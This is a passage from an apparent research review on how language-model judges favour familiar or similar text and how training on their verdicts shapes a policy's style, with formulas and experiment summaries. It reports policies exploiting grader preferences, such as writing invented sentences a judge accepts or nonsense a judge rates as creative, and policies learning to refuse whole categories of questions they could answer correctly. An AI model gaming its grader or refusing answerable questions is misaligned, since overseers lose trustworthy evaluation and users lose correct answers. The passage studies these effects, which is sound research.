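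The comparison with people matters because predictable text is often better, so a judge may be right to prefer it. The team could not test GPT-4, the judge with the highest self-preference score, because OpenAI did not provide the necessary probabilities. One of the paper's examples suggests that GPT-4's preference may have had more to do with its habits as an assistant. Asked to list blue items, GPT-4 first explained that it could not see the user's surroundings, while GPT-3.5 simply gave a list. The human voter preferred GPT-3.5's list, but GPT-4 chose its own answer.

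Familiarity also seems to matter between related models. Awuni and colleagues found that controlling for it cut the family effect by 61 percent. A general measure of similarity in style and meaning did not help predict the judges' choices. That measure was too coarse to pick up habits such as bulleted lists or hedging, so the result is only weak evidence about whether they affect those choices.

Two other studies suggest that familiarity is only part of the explanation. In the programming tests described above, even among the quarter of programs they found most predictable, judges wrongly passed failed tests 1.48 times as often for their own programs as for those of unrelated models. On the study's two other benchmarks, the ratio was close to 1. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, found that most judges preferred answers in English to those in other languages, even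 though the prompt told them to ignore language. In a detailed analysis of one judge, predictability was only weakly related to preference, with correlations of about −0.3 to −0.4 between perplexity and the judge's choice. The judge still leaned toward English over Chinese when the difference in perplexity was held fixed.

Chae and colleagues also count their unlabelled test as evidence against the familiarity explanation. The models chose story ingredients in recognisable patterns, so each judge's own selections should have been the most familiar to it, yet the judges did not favour them. But all the selections drew on the same ready-made sentences, so if familiarity depends on wording, the test had removed most of it.

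### Shared beliefs and errors

Mahbub and Feng expected to reduce self-preference further by having the judge rewrite the rival's answer in its own words, so that the two answers would differ only in content. Instead, both self-preference and recognition increased. With the differences in style gone, the judge apparently chose the answer it agreed with. Style still mattered in another test, where the three larger judges became more willing to choose the rival's correct option if it came with an explanation they had written themselves.

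Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied this kind of agreement on a larger scale. They call two models functionally similar if they tend to give the same answers, and especially the same wrong answers. Their measure, called CAPA, is:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models would choose the same option if each picked at random according to its own probabilities. Chance agreement is how often two unrelated models of the same accuracy would agree. On questions with ten options, two models that each give the right answer a probability of 0.7 would by chance both choose it 49 percent of the time and choose the same wrong answer 1 percent of the time, so chance agreement is 0.50. If they actually agree 60 percent of the time, their CAPA score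 is (0.60 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50), or 0.20.

The team used 8,707 difficult questions that a model could answer either by choosing an option or in its own words. They measured how similar the models were from their multiple-choice answers. Nine judges then marked the written answers right or wrong without an answer key. Each judge gave higher marks to models that were more similar to it, with an average correlation of 0.84. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 percent of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67 percent of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version, however, Qwen2.5-7B had scored 41 percent and Llama-3.1-70B 51 percent.

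Much of the 0.84 correlation reflects accuracy, since good models resemble good judges and deserve higher marks. When Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlations fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. Similarity accounts for roughly 12 to 42 percent of the variation in marks that accuracy does not explain.

A judge without an answer key has to rely on its own knowledge, so it will tend to accept mistakes it would have made itself. This can happen even if the judge has no preference for a particular style. Goel and colleagues measured similarity from choices among fixed options, where style plays no part, so their result mainly concerns content. Similar models may also write alike, and the study did not separate the effects of content and style.

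### Values inherited from the base model

A judge's preferences may also come from the base model it was built on. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied this in reward models, which usually start out as ordinary language models. They gave ten reward models questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and looked at the score for every possible one-word answer. An earlier study by some of the same researchers found that a reward model built on Google's Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest, while one built on Meta's Llama scored "Freedom" highest, even though the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

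The pattern held across 54 versions of the questions. Reward models built on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", while those built on Gemma gave relatively high scores to words about relationships, such as "friends". The underlying language models differed in the same way in the probabilities they gave these words, even before any post-training, so the reward models favoured words that their own base models were relatively likely to write.

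To rule out differences in training, Christian and colleagues trained their own Llama and Gemma reward models with identical data and settings. The gap between the two narrowed early in training but then stopped shrinking, and it remained after about 77,000 comparisons. With around 100,000 comparisons from another dataset, it mostly disappeared, though Qwen reward models still differed from the other two after the same amount of training. A pair of Llama and Gemma reward models trained by other developers still had a large gap after more than 630,000 comparisons, perhaps because their training method preserves more of the base model.

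This is the cleanest evidence that a model's own writing tendencies can carry over into how it scores text, because the team varied the base model and kept the training data fixed. But the answers were single words, and the study concerned values more than style. It also tested reward models, not judges that read an answer and give a verdict. The result suggests that a reward model trained on a judge's labels could have two sets of preferences, one from the judge and one from its own base model.

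### Following judges through training

In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) provide the strongest evidence against the familiarity explanation. Post-training makes a model's writing more predictable, and they asked whether it also teaches the model to prefer predictable writing when it acts as a judge. They followed two 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr (which Tunstall and colleagues trained on GPT-4's preferences), from the base model through supervised fine-tuning and DPO. They also followed OLMo-2 through a final round of reinforcement learning. The models at each stage wrote 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts.

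The writing did become more predictable. To the other family's base model, stories from the trained versions of OLMo-2 were 7 to 9 percent less surprising per token than those from its base version, and Zephyr's were 24 to 25 percent less surprising. (Average surprise is the logarithm of perplexity.)

Each model also judged 200 pairs of stories by the other family, and the researchers estimated how much its choice depended on which story was more predictable, with length held fixed. They read the verdict from the probabilities the model gave to "A" and "B", so they could use base models that can't follow instructions. As a check, they confirmed that every judge could tell real stories from the same words in random order when asked which was "better".

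Training hardly changed their preference for predictable stories. The table converts the main estimates into percentage points for a typical pair. A negative number means the judge leaned toward the less predictable story.

| Judge | Lean toward the more predictable story | Shift in choice when the stories swap places |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, base | 2.3 points | 15 points |
| OLMo-2, final | 2.8 points | 37 points |
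| Zephyr, base | −0.8 points | 15 points |
| Zephyr, final | −2.5 points | 21 points |

(The first column comes from asking which story was better, and the second from asking which was more creative.)

OLMo-2's lean grew by about half a point, while Zephyr's moved in the opposite direction. Display order had a much larger effect, which grew with training. Length also came to matter more. The trained judges of both families increasingly favoured longer stories when asked to pick the more creative one, but when asked to pick the better one, Zephyr favoured longer stories and OLMo-2 shorter ones.

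Training also made the judges unreliable on creativity. When asked which was more creative, none of the trained judges consistently chose a story over a scrambled version of it, and one version of Zephyr chose the scrambled text 87 percent of the time. A judge that strongly favoured predictable text would have chosen the story.

With only ten prompts, the estimates are uncertain. Nik Khah and Bahreini calculate that the preference for predictable stories could have grown by up to 2.7 points on an average pair and by about 5 points on the pairs where the stories differed most in predictability. A five-point preference would still add up over thousands of verdicts.

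The design has other limits. The models are small, and each judge read only stories from the other model family, so the study can't show whether judges favour stories from their own. The researchers measured predictability with base models and never with the trained judge, whereas Wataoka and colleagues used the judge's own probabilities. A trained judge might favour text that training has made more predictable to it, even if a base model gives the same text a low probability.

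The stories in each pair also came from different stages of training. The later ones were more predictable, but they may have differed in other ways that the judges noticed. The researchers tried to make pairs of equally good stories from one model that differed only in predictability. Asking the model for an improbable story did not make its writing less predictable. Making its word choices more random did, but some of the stories stopped making sense. Some of the least predictable of its ordinary stories did not make sense either. Any test of familiarity faces this difficulty, because a judge that rejects unpredictable text may be rejecting it for being bad.

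Post-training did not give these two models a strong preference for predictable prose. This doesn't contradict the finding that some judges overrate text familiar to them, but it makes it harder to assume that every trained judge does.

### One judge's style or a common style

Even if a judge rewards familiar text, a policy trained on its verdicts won't necessarily end up writing like that judge in particular. Chatbots share many habits, such as bulleted lists and a closing offer of help. These may be familiar to most judges, so a policy could pick them up from almost any of them. A pull toward one judge would show in habits that the judge has and other models lack.

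Nik Khah and Bahreini give a rough estimate of how much of the change in a model family's stories is specific to that family. They measured how much more familiar the stories became to the family's own trained model over the course of training, then subtracted the change measured with the other family's trained model. About two-thirds of the change was family-specific for OLMo-2 (0.692 of 1.015 on their scale), and a little under half for Zephyr (0.261 of 0.569). These shares are probably somewhat uncertain, because the models used for scoring had written some of the stories.

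The four explanations imply different kinds of pull. Self-recognition implies a pull towards the judge's own style, provided the judge can tell its text from that of other models. A judge like Llama 2, which could separate its summaries from human ones but not from GPT-4's, might instead reward any text that reads like a chatbot's. Familiarity implies both kinds of pull, in proportions that depend on how unusual the judge's writing is.

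If functional similarity explains the preference, training would pull the policy toward the judge's answers, and toward the judge's style only where its beliefs include ideas about good writing. Goel and colleagues also found that the mistakes of capable models are becoming more alike, so this pull may differ less and less between judges. If the preference comes from inherited values, training would pull the policy toward the outlook of a whole model family, since every judge built on Llama starts with similar values.

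The 6.7-point lift that Awuni and colleagues found is specific to model families, because their method cancels any preference that all the judges share, including a general one for chatbot style. Using a judge from an unrelated family would remove only the family-specific bias. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) similarly warns that, in benchmarks, bias may persist even with a separate family of judges because models learn from overlapping collections of text.

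Training copies of one policy on different judges could show whether a judge's pull on style is specific to that judge or shared by all of them. If it is specific, each copy should move toward its own judge's style and away from the others'. If it is shared, all the copies should change in much the same way.

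## How a preference for familiar text would move a trained model

How far a judge's preferences can move a policy depends on both the reward and the penalty for diverging from the reference model. When training includes this penalty, a short formula gives the optimal policy for any given reward. Adding a preference for familiar text to the reward in that formula shows how strongly training could pull the policy toward the judge.

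### The best policy for a given reward

For each prompt, training tries to maximise the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short proof of what the best policy looks like. At that policy, shifting a little probability from one answer to another brings no gain, so this quantity must be the same for every answer:

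reward − β × log(policy's probability ÷ reference model's probability)

If it were higher for one answer than for another, giving that answer more probability would raise the total. Solving for the policy's probability gives:

π_best(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(r(y) ÷ β)

Here y is a possible answer, r(y) is its reward, and π_ref(y) and π_best(y) are its probabilities under the reference model and the best policy. The sign ∝ means "proportional to". Dividing the right-hand side for each answer by the total over all answers gives probabilities that add up to 1.

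Physicists know this as the Gibbs distribution. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), control theorists had derived it for problems of this kind by 2007, and language-model researchers largely rediscovered it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that DPO has the same optimum if its assumptions about preferences hold.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) use the formula in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* to compare any two answers. If their rewards are equal, the best policy keeps the reference model's odds between them. If one reward is higher by d, the best policy multiplies the odds in favour of that answer by exp(d ÷ β). With β at 0.001, which they call a common setting, a reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds by about 10⁴³.

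*Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which presents a variant of DPO, uses a β of 0.1. A 55-to-45 preference for a style gives it a bonus of about 0.2, which at this β multiplies the style's odds by about 7.4. If training reached the optimum, a style that the reference model uses in 10 percent of its answers would appear in about 45 percent of the trained model's answers.

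### Adding the judge's own writing

Now suppose the reward has two parts:

r(y) = q(y) + λ × log π_J(y)

The first part, q(y), is the answer's quality. In the second, π_J(y) is the probability with which the judge would itself write the answer, and λ sets how much the judge cares about that. Putting this reward into the formula gives:

π_best(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × π_J(y)^(λ/β) × exp(q(y) ÷ β)

The three factors represent the policy's behavior before training, the judge's own writing, and quality. The exponent λ/β measures how strongly the policy is pulled toward the judge's writing, so doubling the judge's preference λ has the same effect on the judge's factor as halving the penalty β.

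Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) published a very similar derivation for human raters in *Verbalized Sampling*. They used the reference model's log-probability to represent how typical a text is. The version above uses the log-probability from a separate judge instead.

Suppose a prompt has three equally good answers, one plain, one list-like and one florid. The reference model assigns them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the judge assigns 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. When λ/β is 1, multiplying each answer's two probabilities gives 0.12, 0.09 and 0.05, and dividing these by their total of 0.26 gives the new policy's probabilities.

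| | Plain | List-like | Florid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Best policy, λ/β = 1 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| Best policy, λ/β = 3 | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| Best policy, λ/β = 10 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| Judge's own writing | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

At 3 the policy's style happens to be very close to the judge's, but at 10 it has moved well beyond it. The judge writes plainly a fifth of the time, while the policy almost never does. The list-like share rises at first and then collapses, so someone measuring it early in training could conclude that the judge favours lists.

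The overshoot occurs because the reward increases with the probability the judge assigns to a text. The policy therefore earns the most by always writing the judge's most probable answer, rather than by matching the judge's mix of answers. In the example, a policy identical to the judge would earn an average log-probability of −1.03, while one that always wrote the florid answer would earn −0.69.

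Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, show this with an identity. They used a judge's log-probability as the actual reward in GRPO, for small models that wrote lists of invented words or numbers. Apart from a constant, the average reward equals:

−KL(policy ‖ judge) − entropy of the policy

The policy can get a higher reward by moving closer to the judge or by lowering its entropy, which means giving less varied answers. In on-policy distillation, a model writes its own text and learns from a teacher's probabilities for it. This method subtracts the policy's own log-probability from the reward, which removes the incentive to become less varied. The policy then gets the highest reward when it matches the teacher exactly, including in how varied its answers are.

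The example treats each style as a single answer, but real styles cover many possible texts, and the formula rewards each text separately. Suppose half of the judge's own answers are florid, spread evenly over 1,000 texts, and 30 percent are list-like, spread evenly over ten stock lists. Each florid text then has a probability of 0.0005 and each list 0.03, so the lists gain more even though the judge writes them less often. A preference for familiar text may therefore favour a judge's most formulaic writing over its most common style.

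Better quality can outweigh the judge's preference for familiar text. In the example, that preference gives the florid answer an advantage of 0.92 × λ over the plain one. If the plain answer's quality advantage is larger than that, training still makes it more likely relative to the florid one.

### When the judge and the reference model are the same

If one model serves as both judge and reference model, the policy has no other model to approach. The formula becomes:

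π_best(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + λ/β) × exp(q(y) ÷ β)

Among equally good answers, training makes common ones more common and rare ones rarer. If three such answers start with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the trained policy gives them probabilities of 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 when λ/β is 1. When λ/β is 3, the probability of the plain answer rises from 0.6 to 0.94. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) call this sharpening in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* and show that, if log-probability is the only reward, the best policy approaches always giving the most likely answer as β shrinks to zero. The effect compounds over repeated rounds if the sharpened model becomes the next judge and reference. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) analyse this process in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*.

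Sharpening can also help. Huang and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each reasoning problem and kept the one to which the model assigned the highest probability. This often gave better results than the usual method of picking the most likely token at each step. Where correct answers tend to be more familiar, a preference for familiarity is partly a preference for quality, and the formula no longer cleanly separates q from λ.

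Human raters can cause sharpening too. Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had marked as equally correct, and found that the raters tended to score the more predictable answer as more helpful. The estimated weight on predictability was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. Some of this preference may be deserved, since equally correct answers can differ in clarity. Either way, a narrowing of style after training isn't in itself evidence of an AI judge's influence.

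A model may keep much of its variety after sharpening. In an illustration by Zhang and colleagues, a model asked five times for a joke about coffee told the same pun each time, but gave five different jokes when asked for a set of five with their probabilities. Across their creative-writing tests, asking for a set of responses with probabilities increased variety by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1.

A judge from another model family can sharpen a policy in nearly the same way. In the settings that Kim and Choi checked, the scores of a judge built on the policy's own starting model correlated at 0.98 to 1.00 with that model's log-probabilities. For a judge from another family, the correlation was still 0.90 to 0.95. Both judges mostly rewarded text that was already likely under the policy. The models had one to two billion parameters and wrote meaningless lists, and the correlation could be lower for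 ordinary prose, where models have more room to differ.

### What one GRPO step does

The formula describes where training would end if it worked perfectly. GRPO gets there, if at all, through many small steps, each based on a handful of answers. To a first approximation, one step changes a habit of the policy, such as ending letters with "warm regards", by the sum over the sampled answers of:

advantage × how much making this answer likelier strengthens the habit

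The habit grows if answers that show it tend to score above their group's average. GRPO subtracts that average, so it makes no difference if the judge scores answers to poem requests more generously than answers to recipe requests. A bonus shared by all the answers to a prompt also has no effect in the formula for the best policy, because it cancels when the probabilities are divided by their total.

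Dividing by the group's standard deviation can magnify a slight preference. Suppose eight answers are equally good, three of them florid, and the judge gives 6.2 to each florid answer and 6.0 to each plain one. The florid answers get an advantage of +1.29 and the plain ones −0.77. If the judge had given the florid answers only 6.02, the advantages would be the same. The preference has much less effect when the answers vary in quality. The scores of the eight notes about a barking dog had a standard deviation of 0.75, so a bonus of 0.2 would be only about a quarter of a standard deviation.

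If all eight answers in a group get the same score, the policy learns nothing from them. Such ties become more common as the policy grows repetitive. After 80 steps, between 4 and 86 percent of Kim and Choi's groups were tied, depending on the setting.

A style also has to appear before training can reward it. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that the expected number of times an answer appears in a group is the group's size multiplied by the answer's probability. A style the policy uses once in a thousand answers will appear in about 8 of every 1,000 groups of eight. One it uses once in ten million would probably not appear among the 936,000 answers needed for one pass through Liu and colleagues' prompts.

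The exact optimum doesn't reflect this limit. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the optimum gives some probability to every answer the reference model could write. In theory, a strong enough preference could make a one-in-ten-million style dominant. In practice, a judge that scores sonnets highly can't teach a policy to write them if the policy never produces anything like one.

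Chance can also affect which style a policy settles on. In a small simulation with three equally correct answers, *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* found that GRPO settled on one of them even when all three started equally likely. An answer that happened to come up more often received more reinforcement, which made it even more frequent. A policy can therefore end up with a uniform style that its judge did not particularly prefer.

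### Training without a penalty

Liu and colleagues left out the penalty by default, which makes β zero and leaves the formula undefined. With no penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answer, or on any mixture of answers tied for first place. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* describes how a policy gets there. Under idealised conditions, the logarithm of the odds between two answers changes at a constant rate, proportional to the difference in their rewards. More training then has the same effect as a smaller β, so the policy passes through the stages in the table in order, and the strength of the pull depends on when the developer stops training.

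Raising the penalty would limit how far the policy moves, but it can also limit learning. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) tested penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.3 on a small Qwen model, using tasks with checkable answers. On one task, PantryPlan, the largest weight preserved nearly all of the model's original variety, and at least one of eight attempts was right 82.5 percent of the time. On another, MathIR, the same weight cut that success rate to 20.7 percent, compared with 81.6 percent for a method that rehearsed correct solutions found earlier in training.

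The formula also describes real training only approximately. GX-Chen and colleagues note that GRPO's penalty may in practice estimate the KL divergence in the opposite direction, from the reference model to the policy. That penalty has a different optimum, although it too favours answers with higher rewards. A real network may also be unable to represent the ideal policy. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a small β then tends to push the policy toward a few outputs, even if the ideal policy is varied.

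### How real verdicts differ from log-probabilities

The λ term is a simple way to describe a tendency in the judge's scores. The judge grades an answer against a rubric, giving it 7 out of 9, for example, and does not output a log-probability. The tendency may be weak or reversed, and it was slightly reversed for Zephyr in Nik Khah and Bahreini's tests. A negative λ would push the policy away from text to which the judge assigns high probability.

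λ may also vary by task. A judge checking a sum has little reason to reward familiar wording, but one comparing two eulogies has few firm standards to go by and may rely on it more. Because a policy trains on many kinds of prompts at once, habits it picks up from the eulogies could spread to other writing. The formula treats each prompt separately and can't predict this.

The log-probability of a whole text usually falls with every added word, so a judge that rewarded it would favour very short answers. When Kim and Choi used it as the reward, the number lists shrank to an average of 29.5 characters. When they used the average log-probability per token instead, the lists stayed close to their original length, at 79.2 characters, and the policy moved only about a sixth as far from its starting point. Many real judges favour longer answers, which suggests that whole-text log-probability describes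 their preferences poorly.

The choice between the two measures also greatly changes the predicted strength of the pull. Suppose two answers are each 200 tokens long and the judge's log-probability for one is higher by an average of 0.1 per token, or 20 over the whole text. With λ/β at 1, the whole-text formula multiplies the odds of the more familiar answer by about 485 million, while the per-token formula raises them by 11 percent. Zhang and colleagues estimated their weights of 0.57 and 0.65 from per-token values, so using those weights in the whole-text formula would greatly exaggerate the effect. The per-token average can also be exploited, because padding an answer with stock phrases can raise it.

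### What a judge writes and what it rewards

Training on a judge's verdicts moves the policy toward text the judge scores highly. This makes the policy write more like the judge only to the extent that the judge gives higher scores to text it would write itself.

The style a judge scores highest can differ a great deal from the style it writes in. Suppose the judge in the three-style example still writes florid answers half the time, but scores lists one point higher than either of the other two styles. With β at 0.5, the best policy writes lists 76 percent of the time. Its florid share falls from 10 percent to 3 percent, and its KL divergence from the judge's writing rises from 0.50 to 0.62.

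A judge can even give its highest scores to text it would almost never write. One version of Zephyr, for example, usually rated scrambled stories as more creative than intact ones, though it would normally write in sentences itself. A policy trained on those ratings could get more reward by writing nonsense, provided it sometimes produced some during training.

This is possible because a judge only has to score a finished text, including one it would never have produced. Huang and colleagues point out that even for a judge that scored purely by log-probability, scoring a given answer is easy, while finding the highest-scoring answer can be computationally intractable. A policy that searches many thousands of answers during training may find texts that the judge scores higher than anything the judge would write.

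## What trained models take from their judges in experiments

No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have directly measured how far training pulls a policy's style toward its judge's. A direct test would collect the policy's answers at intervals during training, have the judge answer the same prompts, and track whether the two sets of answers grow more alike. Researchers have instead followed specific traits that pass from a judge to a policy, such as answer length, a favourite word, a refusal to answer certain questions or a preference for an animal. Their results show that a judge's verdicts can change a policy's habits a great deal, but give much less evidence on whether the new habits resemble the judge's own.

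### How close each experiment comes

Nik Khah and Bahreini come closest to a direct measurement, with familiarity scores for each stage of training. Between supervised fine-tuning and DPO, both families' stories became more familiar to their own final model and, if anything, slightly less predictable to the other family's base model. Preference training therefore seems to have changed the writing in some way other than the general gain in predictability that fine-tuning had already brought. But a model's writing will usually become more like that of its final version during training, whatever the reward. Although GPT-4 judged the responses in Zephyr's preference data, the study did not measure whether Zephyr's stories became more like GPT-4's.

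Two studies derived their training signal from a judge's log-probabilities, so the signal is close to the formula for a preference for familiar text. Kim and Choi used GRPO, while Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, used preference pairs. However, the models they trained wrote lists of numbers or made-up syllables, and the studies mainly tracked a preference for an animal.

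Other experiments used more ordinary verdicts. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) tested what a policy carries over to new questions, but used answers only a few words long. *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (Qian, 2026) trained a small Chinese-language model on a judge's choices and tracked length and stock phrases. *TIGER* (Gu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trained a separate policy for each of three judges, but put every text into neutral wording before scoring it, so its results concern taste in ideas.

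OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a verbal habit in a widely used product but does not identify the kind of grader that rewarded it. Liu and colleagues show that a policy's scores can rise while its writing gets worse. None of these studies compares the policy's text with text the judge wrote.

### Verdicts on single answers

Yue and Vance completed 814 runs training Qwen2.5-7B or Llama-3.1-8B to answer short factual questions or reply "I don't know". A standard run used GRPO with eight answers per question, 750 training questions and a penalty for diverging from the reference model. An answer earned 1 if the grader accepted it and 0 if not, while "I don't know" earned 0.5. Answering therefore had the higher expected reward only when the grader would accept the answer more than half the time. After training, they tested the model on about 750 new questions.

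The grader was an answer key, one of five judges with 8 to 13 billion parameters, or a program with errors the researchers had placed by hand. Each judge gave the probability that an answer was correct, and the researchers set the threshold for accepting the answer.

A judge's mistakes about single answers hardly carry over to new questions. On the training questions, judges accepted wrong answers from the policies they had trained 34 percentage points more often than other judges did, so the policies had learned errors that their judge rewarded. On new questions, the difference was 3 points.

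Training on correct verdicts didn't carry over much to new questions either. As a baseline, Yue and Vance sampled 32 answers per question from the untrained policies and abstained on the questions where the answers agreed least. Policies trained with the answer key, or with the much stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 as judge, were about as good as this baseline at choosing which new questions to answer. Learning from these graders corrected about one extra answer in a hundred.

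Rewarding a policy for answering "Quito" to one question makes it more likely to give that answer to that question, but teaches it nothing it can use on other questions. Yue and Vance explain that a reward can only select among answers the policy already gives, and that the grader is absent when the policy answers a new question. If style worked the same way, a judge's preferences would have little lasting effect.

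### The form of an answer

A policy can repeat a stylistic feature, such as length, on any question. To test whether it would, Yue and Vance built a grader that accepted correct answers and also accepted wrong answers of at least five words 80 percent of the time. In all eight runs, the policy gave longer answers to new questions.

Researchers compared several kinds of grader error by dividing each error's effect on new questions by its effect on training questions. A value of 0 means that none of the effect carried over, and 1 means that all of it did.

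| What the grader did | Share of the effect that carried over |
|---|---|
| Accepted an arbitrary set of wrong answers | 0.01 |
| Accepted wrong answers that other judges rejected | 0.09 |
| Accepted wrong answers that all the judges accepted | 0.26 |
| Accepted long wrong answers | 0.67 |
| Rejected correct answers to certain types of question | 0.77 to 0.87 |

A real judge produced a similar change in form. With OLMo-2 as the judge, Llama began answering one of the three question sets in full sentences, although the prompt asked for only a few words. Its typical answer grew from 15 characters to about 30. Of the questions that Llama had previously got wrong and still answered, it now got about a third right, compared with 12 percent after training with the answer key. Yue and Vance attribute the gain to the longer form rather than to OLMo-2's knowledge.

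The experiment did not test whether OLMo-2 itself answers such questions in full sentences. The result therefore shows that the policy moved toward what its judge rewards, which may not be how the judge writes.

The penalty for diverging from the reference model also limited these changes. In one of three runs without the penalty, a small model from IBM's Granite family answered 590 of 718 new questions with an invented sentence of a kind its judge accepted.

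In Qian's experiment, a judge's moderate preference for shorter essays led the trained model to write much shorter ones. The judge, GLM-5.3-Flash, compared pairs of short Chinese essays written by a 0.6-billion-parameter model. It read each pair twice, with the order swapped, and Qian kept the pairs on which the two verdicts agreed. The judge had chosen the shorter essay in 68 percent of them. After DPO on 240 such pairs, the model's median essay length fell from 237 characters to 75, although the prompts asked for about 300.

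Balancing the lengths only partly solved the problem. When Qian trained on pairs that differed by no more than 30 characters, the median length was still only 121, probably because the judge favoured a conversational style, which also tends to be brief. Adding a term that trained the model to reproduce the preferred essays raised the median to 156. A developer can therefore remove a preference from the labels and still get its effect through a correlated feature.

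The same training moved the model away from some typical chatbot phrasing. Qian had found that constructions such as "not only … but even more" were far more common in model text than in student essays, and the final version's essays no longer contained any of the constructions he counted. So a language-model judge doesn't always reward language models' stock phrases. This judge may be unusual, though, because Qian had first checked that it could tell human writing from model text. The study is also small, with one judge model, one type of essay and eight test prompts.

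### A habit that outgrew its setting

ChatGPT's growing use of the word "goblin" is the best-documented case of a reward making a particular turn of phrase common. In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly familiar in conversation. OpenAI checked for verbal tics and found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175 percent and "gremlin" by 52 percent. Use of these words rose again with GPT-5.4.

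The "Nerdy" personality, which users could choose for ChatGPT, accounted for 2.5 percent of all responses but 66.7 percent of goblin mentions. On average, Nerdy responses contained about 78 times as many goblin mentions as other responses.

OpenAI then compared answers to the same training task with and without the creature words. In 76.2 percent of the datasets examined, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to give higher scores to answers with those words. OpenAI does not report how much higher the scores were, but even a slight difference could have added up over a long training run.

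The reward applied only when the prompt called for the Nerdy personality, but the habit of mentioning creatures also spread to answers without that prompt. As creature mentions rose in Nerdy answers, they rose by nearly the same proportion elsewhere, though from a much lower starting point. Using a penalty or prompt to limit a reward to one task therefore may not confine the habits the model learns from it.

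Supervised fine-tuning also made the habit more persistent. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the example answers it used to fine-tune GPT-5.5, as well as raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. When developers reuse a model's outputs as training examples, a habit that began with a reward can continue after the reward is gone. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026 and removed the reward, but GPT-5.5 had already started training. It mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never offered the Nerdy personality.

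In this case, a small stylistic preference in a reward became a visible habit and spread beyond its original setting. The case doesn't show a judge favouring its own text, because OpenAI does not say whether a language model gave the reward. The Nerdy prompt also asked for playful language, so a grader could have rewarded goblins as a sign that the answer followed instructions. OpenAI's account gives no reason to think the grader would have written about goblins itself.

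### Refusing a whole category

The strongest effect in Yue and Vance's experiments involved different kinds of question. At the usual threshold of 0.5, their Qwen judge accepted 70 to 80 percent of the untrained policies' answers, including many wrong ones, and the policies learned to answer nearly everything. They therefore made the judges stricter. At the strictest setting, a judge accepted only 35 percent of the untrained policy's answers and rejected many that it rated as probably correct. For example, it gave "Rome" a 96 percent chance of being the capital of the Roman Republic but rejected it because the threshold was about 98 percent.

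Llama correctly answered twelve training questions about the capitals of former states, but the strict Qwen judge rejected eleven of the answers. Yue and Vance then tested Llama on former states that had not appeared in training. It replied "I don't know" to 98 percent of the 187 questions it had answered correctly before training. It would not name the capitals of Yugoslavia and Austria-Hungary, but still gave capitals for Kazakhstan and the United States.

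When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", Llama gave the right capital for 94 percent of the questions it had refused, so it had retained most of those answers.

To confirm that the twelve verdicts caused the refusals, Yue and Vance built a grader that copied the rejections of another strict judge. They changed only its verdicts on those twelve answers and left the rest of the training the same.

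| Training answers rejected, out of 12 | Former-state capitals Llama refused | Former-state capitals Qwen refused |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 | 85% | 41% |
| 8 | 91% | 81% |
| 12 | 97% | 76% |

Each figure averages only two runs, and the two Llama runs with no rejections differed widely, at 9 and 54 percent. But the overall effect is large, and a repeat with a more lenient grader gave an even clearer contrast. Llama refused 5 percent of the unseen capitals when the twelve answers were accepted and 90 percent when they were rejected.

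The policy often made a sharper distinction than its judge. At the strictest setting, the OLMo-2 judge rejected 84 percent of Llama's correct answers about former states and 46 percent of those about present-day states. The Llama policies trained on its verdicts refused 89 percent of the first group and only 5 percent of the second. Qwen was less extreme, and in seven of eight comparisons it refused questions about former-state capitals less often than its judge rejected correct answers to them.

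The reward probably explains much of this rounding. Since "I don't know" earned 0.5, a policy that couldn't tell which individual answers its judge would accept did best by refusing any category with an acceptance rate below one half. The OLMo-2 judge accepted 16 percent of the former-state answers, well below that threshold, and 54 percent of the present-day ones, slightly above it. In another test, rejecting 80 percent of the correct answers to a type of question raised refusals on new questions of that type by 39 percentage points, while rejecting 50 percent raised them by only 10.

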